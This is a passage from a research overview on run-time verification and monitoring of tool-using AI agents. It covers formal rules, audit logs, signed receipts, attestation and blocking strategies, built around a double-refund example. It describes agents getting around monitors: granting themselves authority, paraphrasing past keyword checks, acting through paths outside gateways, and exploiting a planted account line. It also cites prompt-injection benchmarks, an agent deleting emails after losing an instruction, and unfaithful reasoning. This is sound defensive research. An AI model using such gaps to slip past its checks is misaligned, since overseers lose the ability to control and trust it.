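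Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had language models write such formulas from English sentences. GPT-3.5, given an explanation of the operators but no examples, got 10% of a 30-sentence test right. A version trained further on 570 pairs of sentences and formulas got 30% right. Current models would probably do much better. Without the further training, GPT-3.5 confused "in the previous step" with "at some point in the past", a mistake that would make rule 1 allow a refund only if the warehouse had confirmed the return in the step just before.

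A single kind of formula may also be unable to express a whole policy clause. Kekatos and colleagues split each clause into a spatial part (where things and data may go), a temporal part (in what order and within what time) and a textual part (what a document says). In one of their scenarios, an aircraft under a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable on its own, so to catch the violation a monitor has to keep a record of the marking, detect that the aircraft has crossed the line, and interpret the free-text note that mentions ammunition.

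The researchers tested this on nine attacks and nine legitimate runs in each of two military settings. With all three parts active and set to refuse doubtful cases, the monitor stopped every attack and refused no legitimate run. Each part alone let 78% of the attacks succeed, and the best pair let 33% succeed. The full combination also made no errors in 400 randomised scenarios per setting. The temporal formulas gave the same verdicts as MonPoly, an independent monitoring program, at every point in the traces.

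However, the researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, and all these tests started with rules already written in formal terms. The tests are good evidence that the monitor applies the formulas correctly, but they don't measure whether the formulas capture what the policy's writers meant.

The agent could still get around correct formulas. Three tools let it put a patient's record in a forbidden place without going through the spatial check, and it could satisfy a rule requiring authority to release a record by granting itself that authority. The researchers closed the first gap by extending the check to those tools, and the second by recording who issued each approval and ignoring the agent's own. Similarly, rule 1 gives no protection if the refund agent can mark a return as confirmed. The textual part is still weak because it looks for a fixed list of words, which an attacker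 can avoid by paraphrasing.

In NOMOS, a language model translates the policy into rules, but Yu and colleagues tightly restrict what it can write. For each domain, a person prepares a list of conditions that a program can evaluate, such as whether a booking is in basic economy. The model matches each policy clause to a condition and to the tools the clause should govern. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the matches that appear in a majority of runs. For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool for those bookings. While the agent runs, the check takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

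The raw translations were often unusable. One policy required the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS automatically checks for structural errors like this. When the researchers turned these checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work.

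A well-formed rule can still have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule compiled from it prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Checking the rule against recordings of successful runs revealed the error, because it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

The finished rules were tested by counting violations of a separate, hand-written set. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the share of the agent's data changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. With the checks in place, the airline agent made a third as many changes but did not complete fewer tasks.

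These figures depend on how one reads the policy. The airline requires explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rate without the checks is 36.8% rather than 66.3%. Both the compiled and the hand-written rules also wrongly treated a cabin upgrade as a change of flight, so they refused upgrades that the policy allows even in basic economy. Comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed this shared error, which is another instance of the oracle problem. The researchers found it by having another model review the refusals and then examining the disputed ones.

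Most of the remaining violations involved missing rules. The compiler found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations fell under two clauses it had never encoded.

### Rules that stay in prose

An operator can also leave the rules in plain language and have a language model check the agent's code, settings or logs against them. Praxen, an open-source tool from the security company Exabeam, works this way. The operator writes a "worker remit", which sets out the agent's job, what it must never do, whom it may deal with and which actions need approval. The model then assigns each rule one of the five statuses in Praxen's *Specification*: verified, gap, partial, vague policy or enforcement not possible.

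The guide *Writing Worker Remits* recommends checking, for each rule, whether someone with the rule and the evidence could tell if the agent satisfies it. A rule requiring human approval for replies to unknown senders passes this test, while "Use good judgment" fails. The four refund rules would pass now that the shop has defined its terms, but "treat customers fairly" would not. The guide also advises caution if an agent writes its own remit, since the remit is supposed to constrain the agent.

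A Praxen report from May 2026 examines a sample customer-service agent that can change airline seats. The agent's remit includes the rule "Customer identity MUST be confirmed before any action that mutates reservation state". The report lists the seat-changing tool's lack of any identity check as critical. This finding concerns what the agent could do, so it holds even if no impostor has ever changed a seat.

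Before each release, the project runs Praxen on twelve agents and compares the results with those saved from earlier runs. Some of the agents are deliberately insecure, and the test notes list flaws that Praxen should find in them. For the other agents, the comparison can reveal a problem that a new version has stopped finding, but not one that every version has missed.

The verdicts also vary between runs. According to Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability*, two runs on identical inputs usually agree on the major findings, but the number of findings at a given severity can differ by two or three. A mistake in the remit can also lead to a false finding. If its writer guesses at a prohibition that the agent was never meant to follow, Praxen can report a critical violation by an agent that is working properly.

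### Tasks that nobody can specify in full

Correct behaviour is unusually easy to specify for refunds. For other tasks people give agents, such as tidying an inbox or getting a software project ready for release, nobody can list in advance every right or wrong action. If verification needs a specification, it might seem to work only for agents too limited to be very useful.

A check can find errors without a complete specification, which is probably too much to expect. For example, two refunds for one order are wrong whatever else the agent was doing. But when the rules are partial, a pass means only that the agent broke none of them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a guard that rechecks a list of declared safety conditions when an agent writes to a database. In 3,520 scripted trials covering those conditions, the guard let through no unsafe writes.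 The researchers then added five hazards that the list did not cover, and the guard missed all five.

General prohibitions cover more unforeseen cases, but they also block good actions. Zheng and colleagues also tried a guard that blocked a write if anything had changed since the agent read the data. It blocked the write in all 1,600 trials where the change was harmless, while the guard with specific conditions blocked none of them. General prohibitions can do the most harm in open-ended work. In a simulated workplace chat, Yu and colleagues' rules largely barred the agent from messaging people or opening links that the user had not named. The rules stopped every attack, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because tasks such as summarising an article a colleague posted require the agent to act on things it finds by reading.

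Another option is for the agent to ask before doing anything its rules don't list. This takes people's time and can leave a task unfinished. In one of the airline runs, a customer confirmed a booking, which then failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the check blocked it because the customer had approved only the first attempt, and the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. The same caution would, however, have stopped the shop's second refund. Sometimes there is also nobody to ask. Yu and colleagues had to drop a confirmation step from their bank policy because the simulated customers gave one instruction and never replied.

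The remaining option is review by a person or another model, who can object to an action that no rule anticipated. When Yu and colleagues had a language model read the whole conversation before each change, the agent completed about as many tasks as with fixed rules, but the runs took 74% longer on average. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 of the agents' changes, and it agreed with their hand-written checker only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements over the rules that the checker covered, 30 were the model's mistakes about facts that could be checked in the transcript, such as whether a flight had already departed. Another 43 were about what counts as confirmation. A better reviewer would make fewer factual mistakes, but the disagreements about confirmation will persist until the airline defines it.

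## Recording enough evidence to judge an agent

Even after an operator has settled what its rules mean, checking an agent against them requires the facts they refer to. To apply "refund an order at most once", a program needs a record of which order each refund was for and whether the earlier one went through. Many logs omit such facts because engineers designed them to find slow, costly or broken components. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for these logs, now has a vocabulary for AI agents. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) describes it as covering details such as which model answered, how much text it processed and how long each operation took, but these details would not show whether the first refund went through.

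Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

### What a verdict needs

Someone judging the refund agent could need any of the following:

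- the instructions in force at the time and who gave them, since a supervisor may be able to authorise an exception that a customer cannot
- the content the agent had read, such as an email with a planted command
- the full arguments and result of each call, including the order number
- any approval, with the order and amount it covered
- the versions of the model, tools, policy and permissions in use
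- which agent handed over the task, if another one did, and with what limits

The approval entry is easy to get wrong. In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one message, but the server that issues permissions has no grant for that recipient and attachment. Under the firm's policy the email was unauthorised, and this one exception disproves the claim. If the server's records for that hour had been lost, the right verdict would be "undecidable", which Zhao treats as separate from a pass or a failure.

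Records should show which version of an agent's settings was in force, because settings change. Goli (2026) notes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a least-privilege policy does not prove the agent had least privilege when an incident occurred. Even detailed logs can omit the links between agents. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), different ways of delegating a task can leave identical ordinary records. The five agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) each write their own log, so an investigator has to join the logs to follow one request.

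*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when these fields are missing. The study replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, through a monitor with rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, so the payment rule flagged every payment. Adding an approval field to the log would not have helped, because the benchmark gives the agent one message and no later chance to ask for permission. In τ-bench, where simulated customers do reply, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before a change.

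Recording where information came from reduced the monitor's false alarms. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier in the transaction history, and in the other, to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The final call alone isn't enough to tell the two runs apart. Changing the rule to flag only payments to accounts absent from earlier account data reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% of runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but a larger pool of runs from other models showed the same drop in false alarms.

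The researchers then attacked their own monitor by planting a single line formatted like an account entry. The monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the monitor accept an account number only from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made, which stopped every tested version of the attack without reducing detection. The record therefore has to tie each piece of content to the call that produced it, because an attacker could have written any label inside the content.

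### Which fields decide the double refund

The lamp error is common. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain, for example by losing the service's reply. The agent made an equivalent request again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of the runs where the reply was lost. The uncertainty was deliberate, so neither figure is an everyday error rate.

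A repeated request is not always wrong. Suppose the agent sends two requests, a few seconds apart, to refund the same customer 180 dollars, and never receives a reply to the first. The second request could be a mistaken duplicate. But the customer might be owed refunds for two broken lamps bought in separate orders, or the first payment might have failed.

| Field | Duplicate refund | Two broken lamps | Failed first payment |
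|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, tool and amount | Same in both requests | Same in both requests | Same in both requests |
| Reply to the first request | None | None | None |
| Order number | Same | Different | Same |
| Payment service's record of the first request | Paid | Paid | Not paid |
| Verdict on the second refund | Error | Correct | Correct |

A reviewer can judge the case from the order number and the payment service's record together. The agent's log could include the order number, but not whether the first payment succeeded, because the agent never found out.

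Two more fields would help prevent the error. The first is a count of how many refunds the shop has authorised for this order and how many the agent has used. Xu and colleagues found that single-use permission tokens did not stop duplicates, because the issuing system gave the agent a new token for each repeated request. A lasting count, tied to the action and the user's confirmation, did stop them. The second field is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program retries a request. If the payment service recognises the key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The trace would then contain two requests but only one payment, so a monitor that counted requests would raise a false alarm.

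### Actions missing from the record

A verdict also depends on whether the record is complete. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) compares what run-time controls record with what a sensor observed in the operating system's kernel, the core program through which other software reaches files and the network. It identifies 15 kinds of path by which an agent's action can take effect, and eight control designs, ranging from no control, through a gateway in front of the agent's tools, to a control inside the kernel.

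The researchers concluded that the simplest gateway design is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. Permission checks built into the agent's own software cover five. A control in the kernel could cover 13, but it detects low-level operations without identifying the tool or task they belong to. Every design outside the kernel misses the same five paths, so an operator cannot cover them by combining those designs. Most of the existing products the researchers classified use the designs with narrower coverage.

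The experiments supported this analysis, but they covered only four of the paths, so the results for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. The researchers ran 15 scripted actions under each design. With a gateway and built-in permission checks working together, eight of the 15 actions took effect unchecked in every run. A real kernel-level product also missed eight, though its position would allow it to check many more. An action counted as "checked" if it crossed a point where the control applied its policy, whether or not the decision was right.

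A clean report means only that the control detected no problems in the actions it monitored. If the control covers one path in 15, the report is weak evidence about the agent as a whole, however good the control's rules are. Before relying on the report, an operator would want to know the control's measured coverage in the operator's own installation.

Some actions allow a simpler test of completeness. Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log, in both directions, with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. Every refund, for example, has to pass through the payment service, whatever path the agent's request took. If the service's ledger shows a payment with no matching log entry, the log has a gap. If the log shows a refund with no matching payment, the refund either failed or was invented. The shop has no such ledger for the courier's online claim form, so if the agent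 filed a false claim through an unrecorded path, the shop might learn of it only from the courier.

### Signed receipts and protected storage

A complete record is of little use if the agent, or someone who has taken control of it, can change it afterwards. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a signed receipt for every action:

R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

For a refund, the system would produce it as follows:

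1. A wrapper around the payment tool intercepts the agent's request and notes an identifier (id) and the tool's name.
2. The wrapper computes a hash of the arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing the data in any way changes the fingerprint.
3. The wrapper forwards the request, waits for the result and hashes that too.
4. A separate signing service adds a digital signature (σ) to these fields and the time (t), using a private key that the agent does not have.
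5. The system adds the receipt to a store that accepts new entries but does not let the agent edit or delete old ones.

Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the receipt has not changed. Someone who also has a copy of the arguments can hash them and check that the result matches the hash in the receipt. If the refund request contains only the order number and the amount, the two lamp receipts will have the same argument hash, which makes the repetition easy to spot. If the request also contains something that changes each time, such as a new token, the hashes will differ. A hash also cannot replace the order number, because a checker cannot read the number back from it.

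Gupta argues that an agent cannot act undetected under this design, because every valid tool call passes through the wrapper. The guardscope results give reason to doubt this, since agents can also act without going through the wrapper. In Gupta's tests, the receipts were enough to reconstruct the agent's actions perfectly in 85% of 150 episodes.

The wrapper is also on the agent's side of the connection. When the payment service's reply got lost, the wrapper had no result to hash, so the receipt could at best record a timeout. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. The shop would then find two receipts from the payment service, each recording a successful payment, and neither the agent nor the company running it could forge them. The main obstacle is that services have to agree to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that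 none had yet done so. A set of valid receipts can also be incomplete. If a log holds twenty receipts but returns only ten, all ten will pass every check.

The store can make tampering detectable by linking its entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing only those at the last entry, which had no successor. Adding a hash over each batch of entries revealed those too. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the history. To detect that, the researchers published a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, outside the operator's control.

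None of this guarantees that the entries are true, because an attacker who takes over the machine that writes the log can add false entries with valid hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that their system does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder.

### What attestation proves

A signed receipt is one form of attestation, which is signed evidence that a specific action took place or that specific software was running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that provides evidence of which software was running. It lets a customer verify that an agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens what the agent does or says.

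The guardrail runs in a protected area of a computer, which hashes the program as it loads. The program then hashes the user's input together with the agent's response, and the hardware platform signs both hashes to produce an attestation. The user checks the signature and confirms that the first hash matches the published code and the second matches the messages exchanged. In the researchers' tests, verification detected every change to the guardrail, the attestation or the response.

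But the attestation proves only that the guardrail ran. One guardrail the researchers tested caught just 54% of unsafe content. An unsafe answer it missed would still come with a valid attestation, and the researchers warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. Receipts have the same limit in the lamp example, where both refunds would have valid receipts because the agent made both calls.

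*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system whose signature covers both an event and a verdict on whether the agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. The verdict still depends on those constraints. If nobody had included "one refund per order", the system could attest that the second refund complied.

### What changes between the calls

Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails after her instruction to wait for approval disappeared from its compressed history. A log of tool calls would show the deletions but not when the instruction was lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) proposes recording what happens at such moments. It focuses on the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, assembles its input, and moves information between the model's working context, history, long-term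 memory and the outside world.

They distinguish three ways a transfer can go wrong. The harness can let in unchecked content, lose something while rewriting, or restore an earlier state only in part. For example, a refund agent might crash after paying a refund and restart from a state saved before the payment. It would then pay again, even though its history would be consistent.

At each of eight types of transfer, the harness writes a record in a hash chain. The record has six parts:

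- the type of transfer, the step, the time and the hash of the previous record
- who or what acted, and under which approval, with a count of how often the agent has used it
- hashes of the incoming information, with labels for its source and sensitivity
- the same for the outgoing information
- the checks that ran, and the user's instructions still in force
- identifiers that tie any saved state to the matching state on the model's server

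In Yue's case, such a record could have listed "wait for approval" before the compression and shown that it was missing afterwards, before the agent deleted anything. A simple comparison is enough to check items such as order numbers, but checking whether a summary has kept an instruction in different words takes another model call.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a planted fault. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults, with no false alarms, and traced the same share to the right step. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. Records modelled on OpenTelemetry exposed 23.3% and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs. When the fields that track where information came from were removed from the full records, the share of faults traced to the right step fell to 48.3%.

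The researchers planted six kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal, so the 98.3% is probably higher than an operator would see with live agents and unplanned errors. The gap between the systems is still informative, because several of the faults happened inside the harness, where a log of tool calls doesn't record them.

### Volume and privacy

Text records take little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. That excludes the full text, which the harness stores separately. Agents that work through a screen need far more space, because the original screenshots for a thousand transfers can take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. In Jin and colleagues' tests, running software in a protected area slowed the guardrails and responses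 by 25% to 38%, and the computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the content that helps a checker most is often personal. A customer's complaint might include an address, a photograph of their home or an account of an illness. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, always collects totals such as the number of tool calls, but keeps traces with the text of prompts and tool arguments only for users who opt in. This respects users' choices, but the operators cannot judge other users' runs in the same detail.

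Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution with a recorder that encrypts each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive only the keys to those three. The refund agent's operator could keep order numbers, amounts and payment results readable for routine checks, and encrypt customers' letters until a dispute makes one relevant. Goli also suggests matching the amount of evidence to the risk, since an agent that summarises public documents requires less evidence than one that moves money.

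### The agent's own account

Researchers disagree about whether to record a model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may forbid logging it.

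An agent's written reasoning is also an unreliable explanation of its behavior. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text, so any single figure deserves caution.

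An agent's account is more useful when there is a separate record to compare it with. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that checks what an agent says a tool returned against a signed receipt, so it can detect an agent that reports five results when the tool returned three. If the refund agent wrote "the first payment failed, so I will try again", the payment service's ledger would show that the first payment had gone through. The agent's statement would still help the shop discover that the agent had treated a missing reply as a failed payment.

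## Checking sequences of actions against rules

Suppose the shop's records show two refunds for one lamp, while rule 2 allows only one. A person comparing the records with the rule would see the conflict in seconds, but nobody can do this for thousands of payments a day. In run-time verification, a program called a monitor reads a running system's trace and checks it against a formal specification.

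*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contrasts monitoring a system as it runs with proving before release that it will always behave correctly. Such a proof needs a complete model of the system, and nobody has one for a large language model, which is opaque and can respond differently to the same input. A monitor doesn't need a complete model because it checks only what the agent does in the current run.

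### From events to verdicts

A monitor repeats four steps:

1. An event arrives, such as a tool call, a tool's reply or a message from the warehouse.
2. The monitor works out which facts in its rules the event makes true. For example, a call to the payment tool might count as "refund".
3. It updates a small stored state.
4. It gives a verdict on each rule.

The monitor can keep its state small by storing only what it needs to check its rules. For the rule "refund an order at most once", it stores a single yes or no per order for whether a refund has happened, regardless of how many events the order has.

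*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if it will hold however the run continues, violated if it will fail however the run continues, and undecided otherwise. Many verdicts are undecided during a run because later actions could still satisfy or break the rule.

Errors often enter at step 2. In their work on the military evacuation agent, Kekatos and colleagues point out that a single call can make several facts true at once, for example by opening a channel and giving a record a new location. A monitor that treats these as successive events stretches every time limit in its rules, and the mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't show in the monitor's output. Their monitor also adds a fourth verdict by splitting "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". This prevents a component with uncertain output,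 such as one that interprets free text, from producing a definite refusal.

### The refund rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for rules about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977. The refund rules need only a few symbols:

| Symbol | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false at this event |
| p → q | p implies q | if p is true at this event, so is q |
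| X p | next p | p is true at the next event |
| G p | always p | p is true at this event and every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at this event or some later one |
| O p | once p | p is true at this event or some earlier one |

Some writers use □ for G, ◇ for F and ○ for X. The operator O belongs to an extension of LTL that can also refer to the past. For a single order, the four rules become:

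1. G(refund → O confirmed)
2. G(refund → X G ¬refund)
3. G ¬overpaid
4. G(confirmed → F≤5 days refund)

The first formula is the earlier one for rule 1 with G in place of H, so it looks forward from the first event. The second means that no event after a refund may be another refund.

Plain LTL cannot express rules 3 and 4. Its basic statements are only true or false, so it cannot add up payments. Ordinary code has to keep the total and set "overpaid" to true when the total exceeds what the customer paid. LTL also measures time in events rather than days, so rule 4 needs a version with time limits. In their study of recorded agent runs, Kekatos and colleagues used a logic that has time limits and can also express "for every order", so there is no need to write a separate formula for each order. In one of their examples, an agent may export data only if someone consented in the previous 24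 hours. The monitor passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export when it was made after 48 hours.

### The double refund, event by event

Now suppose the agent looks up the lamp order, the warehouse confirms the return, and the agent refunds 180 dollars twice.

| Event | Return confirmed | Total refunded | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
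| 1. Lookup | No | 0 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. Return confirmed | Yes | 0 | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; timer starts |
| 3. Refund 180 | Yes | 180 | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; timer stops |
| 4. Refund 180 | Yes | 360 | Satisfied | **Violated** | **Violated** | Undecided |

Rule 1 is satisfied from the second event on, because every later refund will have a confirmation before it. Rule 2 is still undecided after the first refund, but the second refund permanently violates it. Rule 4 stays undecided because its formula would apply again if the warehouse recorded another confirmation.

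Alamdari and colleagues compute such verdicts by rewriting the formula after each event, so that it always states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Rule 2 goes through three versions:

- before any refund: G(refund → X G ¬refund)
- after the first refund: G ¬refund
- after the second refund: false

The rewritten formula is the monitor's stored state. A person can read it to see which rule failed. The operator can also add a rule without rebuilding the monitor.

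If the monitor sits between the agent and the payment service, it can block the fourth event before any money moves. But it first has to determine whether the third event was a refund. The agent's trace doesn't show this because the service's reply was lost, so the monitor has to query the payment service.

### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce if it watches a single run and can intervene only by stopping that run. The program has to decide from the events so far, so it should stop a run only if no continuation would be acceptable. Otherwise, it might stop a run that would have complied with the rule. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, such as rule 2, and not liveness properties, such as rule 4 without its deadline.

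*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against temporal rules. No partial run can break a liveness property, so the system doesn't use these properties to block calls and checks them after the run ends.

Schneider's result covers monitors that can only stop a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one. The shop could have a program pay any outstanding refund on the fifth day, and rule 4 would then hold whatever the agent did. But that program would be doing part of the agent's job, and someone would have to check its payments too.

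Some rules cannot be checked from a single run, even with a complete record of it. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to let a customer's health affect the size of a refund. A customer mentions an illness in a letter, and the agent pays 150 dollars instead of 180. The trace shows that the agent read the letter and then paid too little, but not whether the illness made the difference. To find out, the shop would have to run the agent again on the same letter without the illness and compare the amounts. Computer scientists call rules that compare several runs hyperproperties, and they include many rules about the flow of information. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their language cannot express hyperproperties.

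A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "never set a refund after reading health information". It can check this rule on a single run, but the rule also blocks runs in which the agent read that information and ignored it.

### Checking a call before it runs

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, later presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, introduced a language for rules that act while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, such as the start of a financial transaction; a condition, such as an amount above a threshold; and a response, such as asking the user for confirmation or making the agent re-examine what it has done. The researchers built versions for agents that execute code, agents that control a physical or simulated body, and self-driving vehicles.

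AgentSpec's rules mainly concern the current step. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, wanted rules that cover the order of calls and can also consult the systems behind the tools. They built Agent-C, in which rule 1 would look roughly like this:

Before(refund(order = a), True, check_return(order = b), a == b && output == "confirmed")

In words, before any refund the agent must have checked the return of the same order and received the answer "confirmed". Agent-C then treats each call as follows:

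1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and asks a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule.
3. If one could, the call goes ahead.
4. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message in the model's input instead.

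With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the faulty call and continue from there. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole input again, which costs more.

One test case resembles the shop's. A customer returns an entire order that was paid for by credit card and asks for the refund to go to a PayPal account. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to refund the PayPal account. Agent-C looked up the original method in the order database and blocked the call, and the agent passed the case to a person. The shop could handle the lost reply with a similar lookup. Checking with the payment service whether the order has already been refunded would block the duplicate and allow a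 retry after a failed payment.

The tests of Agent-C used simulated customer service for a retailer (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), plus 17 adversarial tasks for each. In the version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presented at ICLR 2026, Agent-C raised conformance with the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, which counts only tasks completed within the policy, rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Part of the gain in utility may come from runs that would otherwise have reached the right result by breaking the policy.

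In the 2025 version, agents built on open-weight models conformed 37.8% of the time without a guardrail and 82.3% of the time with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's own developers might have achieved a higher rate with it.

The 100% result is expected because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never passes a call that makes a violation of its rules inevitable. This guarantee does not establish that the rules capture what the retailer wanted. It is also weaker for actions that the agent must still take. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the model tries to finish with one still open, Agent-C can mark the ending as an error but cannot make the model close the file.

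The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data the tools use. In the shop, a member of staff might refund the lamp by hand between Agent-C's check and the agent's payment. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that checked a database and then wrote to it in a separate step. In scripted trials that forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no guard. When changes came at random times, the guard allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Such conflicts are therefore rare in ordinary use, but the shop can prevent them by having the payment service check for an earlier refund in the same step as it pays.

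### Blocking, warning and resampling

Once a monitor detects that a call would break a rule, the operator has to choose what happens next. The choice affects how often the agent still finishes its task.

Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses on seven models. They wrote twelve kinds of task that imitate common procedures, such as checking a list of records one at a time, and required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so that a model could not guess the procedure from general knowledge. A compliance score measured how well each run followed the rules:

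C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

If the shop gave its four rules equal weight, the double refund would score 0.5, because it breaks two of them. A run that paid the right amount a day late would score 0.75.

Under "block-and-warn", the system refused a call that broke a rule and told the model why, but allowed the call if the model resent it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the system ended the run if the model repeatedly broke the same rule. Each model had 360 runs per setting.

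| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The warning improved compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the two that had done best without it. It also raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points on average. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models, because a run that ends early cannot recover and leaves required steps undone. Block-and-warn therefore looks like the better default, but it would be a poor choice for refunds, because an agent that has received no confirmation is likely to send the same request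 again, and the second attempt would go through.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether an agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues varied the notice that agents received when blocked from making changes that had become unsafe. Agents tried again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the record's version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy, compared with 1.6% when they were given the current data and told which condition had failed. The study used small models that run on local hardware, so the rates may differ for stronger agents. Even so, a system can send "refused: this order received a 180-dollar refund at 14:02" as easily as "refused".

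A task can continue after a monitor refuses a call. In simulated missions with the evacuation agent, Kekatos and colleagues found that a planner with no knowledge of the policy usually violated it, while a monitor that blocked calls that would break the policy prevented every violation. About four in five of these missions still reached an acceptable outcome after a refusal.

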